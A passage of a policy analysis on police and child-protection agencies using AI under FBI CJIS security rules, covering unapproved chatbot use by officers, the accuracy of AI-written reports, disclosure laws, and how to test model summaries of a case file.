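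The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) rests on more evidence but has a clearer conflict of interest. It draws on a roundtable of leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast. Microsoft, which sells approved AI tools to police, hosted the roundtable and helped pay for it. One participant said of officers, "They may not be using it with anybody's approval. But they are using it." The institute also reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool and 44% had given nobody any training on AI.

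Neither percentage is possible with 13 agencies, since 11 of 13 would be 85% and six would be 46%. Both figures, and a third in the same brief, fit 18 answers, so the survey probably counted people, some of them from the same agency. A group of leaders who accepted an invitation to discuss AI can't represent the country's 18,000 agencies. The institute also didn't compare agencies that ban AI with agencies that don't.

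Belanger doesn't make that comparison either. In the public cases, staff also used unapproved tools where no ban existed. Staff in Victoria's department visited ChatGPT before the regulator ordered a block, and the Seattle sergeant used it when his department had no AI policy. So a department that drops its ban shouldn't expect unapproved use to stop.

The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. An officer with that workload, a phone and no approved tool will be tempted to use a chatbot. Banning chatbots without providing a replacement quite plausibly moves some use to personal phones and stops some officers from starting, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

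A useful study would give an approved tool to a randomly chosen half of a large department's precincts and anonymously survey officers in every precinct before and after. If unapproved use fell only where officers got the tool, that would be the evidence the argument now lacks. Handlogten's current survey of agencies, which has no vendor sponsor, will close its first round of data on February 16, 2027. Each agency is asked for one response, preferably from command staff, so the survey should show which departments have bans, but it is a poor way to find out what patrol officers do.

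Belanger would still forbid staff to put evidence, investigative material or personal information into public tools, as the FBI's rules already do for CJI. The disagreement is about whether a department must also supply a better tool. The CJIS rules make that harder, especially for small departments, because every added contract term, fingerprint check and log review makes an approved tool slower and more expensive to get. States can reduce the delay and expense by approving a few services for everyone. Relaxing the rules would also reduce them, but would give up the protection that makes an approved tool worth having.

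One agency at the roundtable avoided vendors. In two weekends, a deputy built a program to transcribe investigative interviews, and the agency expected it to cost under $100,000 a year to run. That is impressive, but a chief should ask who tested the program.

### What a security standard doesn't examine

A service can meet every CJIS requirement and still write false reports. The policy's security rules do not test whether a summary is accurate, require anyone to tell a defendant that a model wrote it, or determine whether the police should be analyzing someone's messages at all. This becomes a problem when a department treats "CJIS compliant" as permission to use the service.

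Belanger suggests asking AI vendors where they store data, how they train their models, whether they train on the department's data, and whether the product meets CJIS and government cloud standards. These are sensible questions, but the answers would not reveal the product's error rate.

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, looked at how language models could affect criminal cases in England and Wales. They identified 15 police tasks that a model could perform, such as drafting witness statements or finding gaps in the evidence, and 17 risks. They then worked out more than 40 examples of harm. Two of them start from the same error, in which a model adds something to a witness statement that the witness didn't say:

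1. The evidence was weak, the addition makes it look stronger, and prosecutors charge someone they would otherwise have left alone.
2. The evidence was strong, the defense spots the addition, and a reliable witness loses credibility.

Neither case involves an intruder or a careless employee, and perfect encryption would make no difference. Both examples are hypothetical, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

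Dan Clark, a prosecutor in King County, Washington, refused to accept AI-written reports from the county's 39 police agencies. He told Astrachan and colleagues that Axon wouldn't share data on how often Draft One invents facts. A memo from his office, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. An officer who signs such a report has certified something false, and defense lawyers can raise it whenever that officer testifies.

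California now requires police to disclose AI-written reports, and there are similar proposals in other states. Handlogten lists a New York proposal, from the state attorney general's office for investigating police misconduct, that would have police agencies inventory their AI, publish a policy and disclose AI use in reports. Washington State's AI task force recommended public disclosure and a signed statement from the officer that the report is accurate.

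Defenders of the CJIS policy can fairly say that it was never meant to cover accuracy or civil liberties. The FBI is responsible for its databases and has no particular skill in judging written reports, and a rulebook that covered these questions as well as security would take even longer to change. The sensible response is to require separate approvals for security, accuracy and civil liberties, each signed by a different person. The head of IT can judge encryption, but a prosecutor and a training sergeant are better placed to judge whether a model's reports can go to court.

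Most departments couldn't measure accuracy on their own, so the Federation wants the Justice Department's research arm to test each product and major update and publish the results, as NIST does for facial recognition. Local checks would still matter. Boulder's police, for example, tried comparing AI-written reports with the video once a month. GSA's contract clause requires companies to use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritize accuracy and indicate uncertainty, and it lets the government run its own automated tests. "Reasonable efforts" is a soft standard, but the right to test is worth copying.

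In June 2026, Britain opened PoliceAI, a center with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for the 43 police forces of England and Wales. Police chiefs there have also agreed on six principles for every force, including that AI should be transparent and explainable. Applying the principles is harder than agreeing to them, but a small American department has no similar center to ask for help.

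Civil liberties are the hardest concern to address through any of these sets of rules. A secure model makes it easy to read ten thousand seized messages, but staff screening cannot settle whether a detective should. Courts, legislatures and city councils have to decide that, preferably before agencies get the software.

### A child protection office and its case notes

Suppose a county child protection office wants a model to summarize a 200-page file in two pages before a court hearing. The file contains notes of home visits, emails from a school, a doctor's letter and the foster family's address. It also contains an FBI background check on the foster mother, and a police report that mentions the father's earlier arrest, which the officer found in an FBI index.

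If the office applies the policy unchanged, only the background check and the line about the arrest are clearly criminal justice information. The office could remove both and send the rest to any service that other laws allow. In practice it would miss some of this information, because a caseworker may have written "her check came back fine" in the notes of a home visit. The policy also doesn't protect the foster family's address.

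**The policy with AI terms** gives the same two items better protection, with a clear ban on training and prompt notice of violations. It doesn't change the protection for the other 198 pages or so.

Extending the policy to the whole file would require a signed addendum, screened staff, a log and immediate reports of any incident. This would protect the address from the provider's unscreened reviewers, and nobody would have to sort the pages. The office would need legal authority for the fingerprint checks and someone to review the logs every week. The model could still leave the most serious risk out of the summary, and no rule would require anyone to check for that.

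An office can also use the CJIS rules as one layer among several. State confidentiality law covers the file, the CJIS rules cover the FBI material, and a contract based on GSA's clause covers retention, training and changes to the model. The office adds its own requirements that a caseworker check the summary against the notes and that the office keep the first draft for the parents' lawyer. This option deals with the most problems, but only if somebody at the state level writes the contract, since few counties have a lawyer who could.

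The layered answer is best for this office, with one change taken from the extension. The office should apply the contract terms and staff screening that the FBI requires for the two items to the entire file, because sorting 200 pages by source would take longer than writing the summary by hand. A government cloud with CJIS support may cost more (Google adds a 20% surcharge), but the office can buy it without asking the FBI for anything.

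It should also test the summaries before relying on them, and a small test would be misleading. If the model leaves out a serious risk in 2% of summaries, a trial on 20 closed cases has only about a one-in-three chance of including one such failure. With 150 closed cases, the chance is about 95%. At forty minutes a case, the larger test would take a supervisor 100 hours, and a state agency could run it once on behalf of every county.
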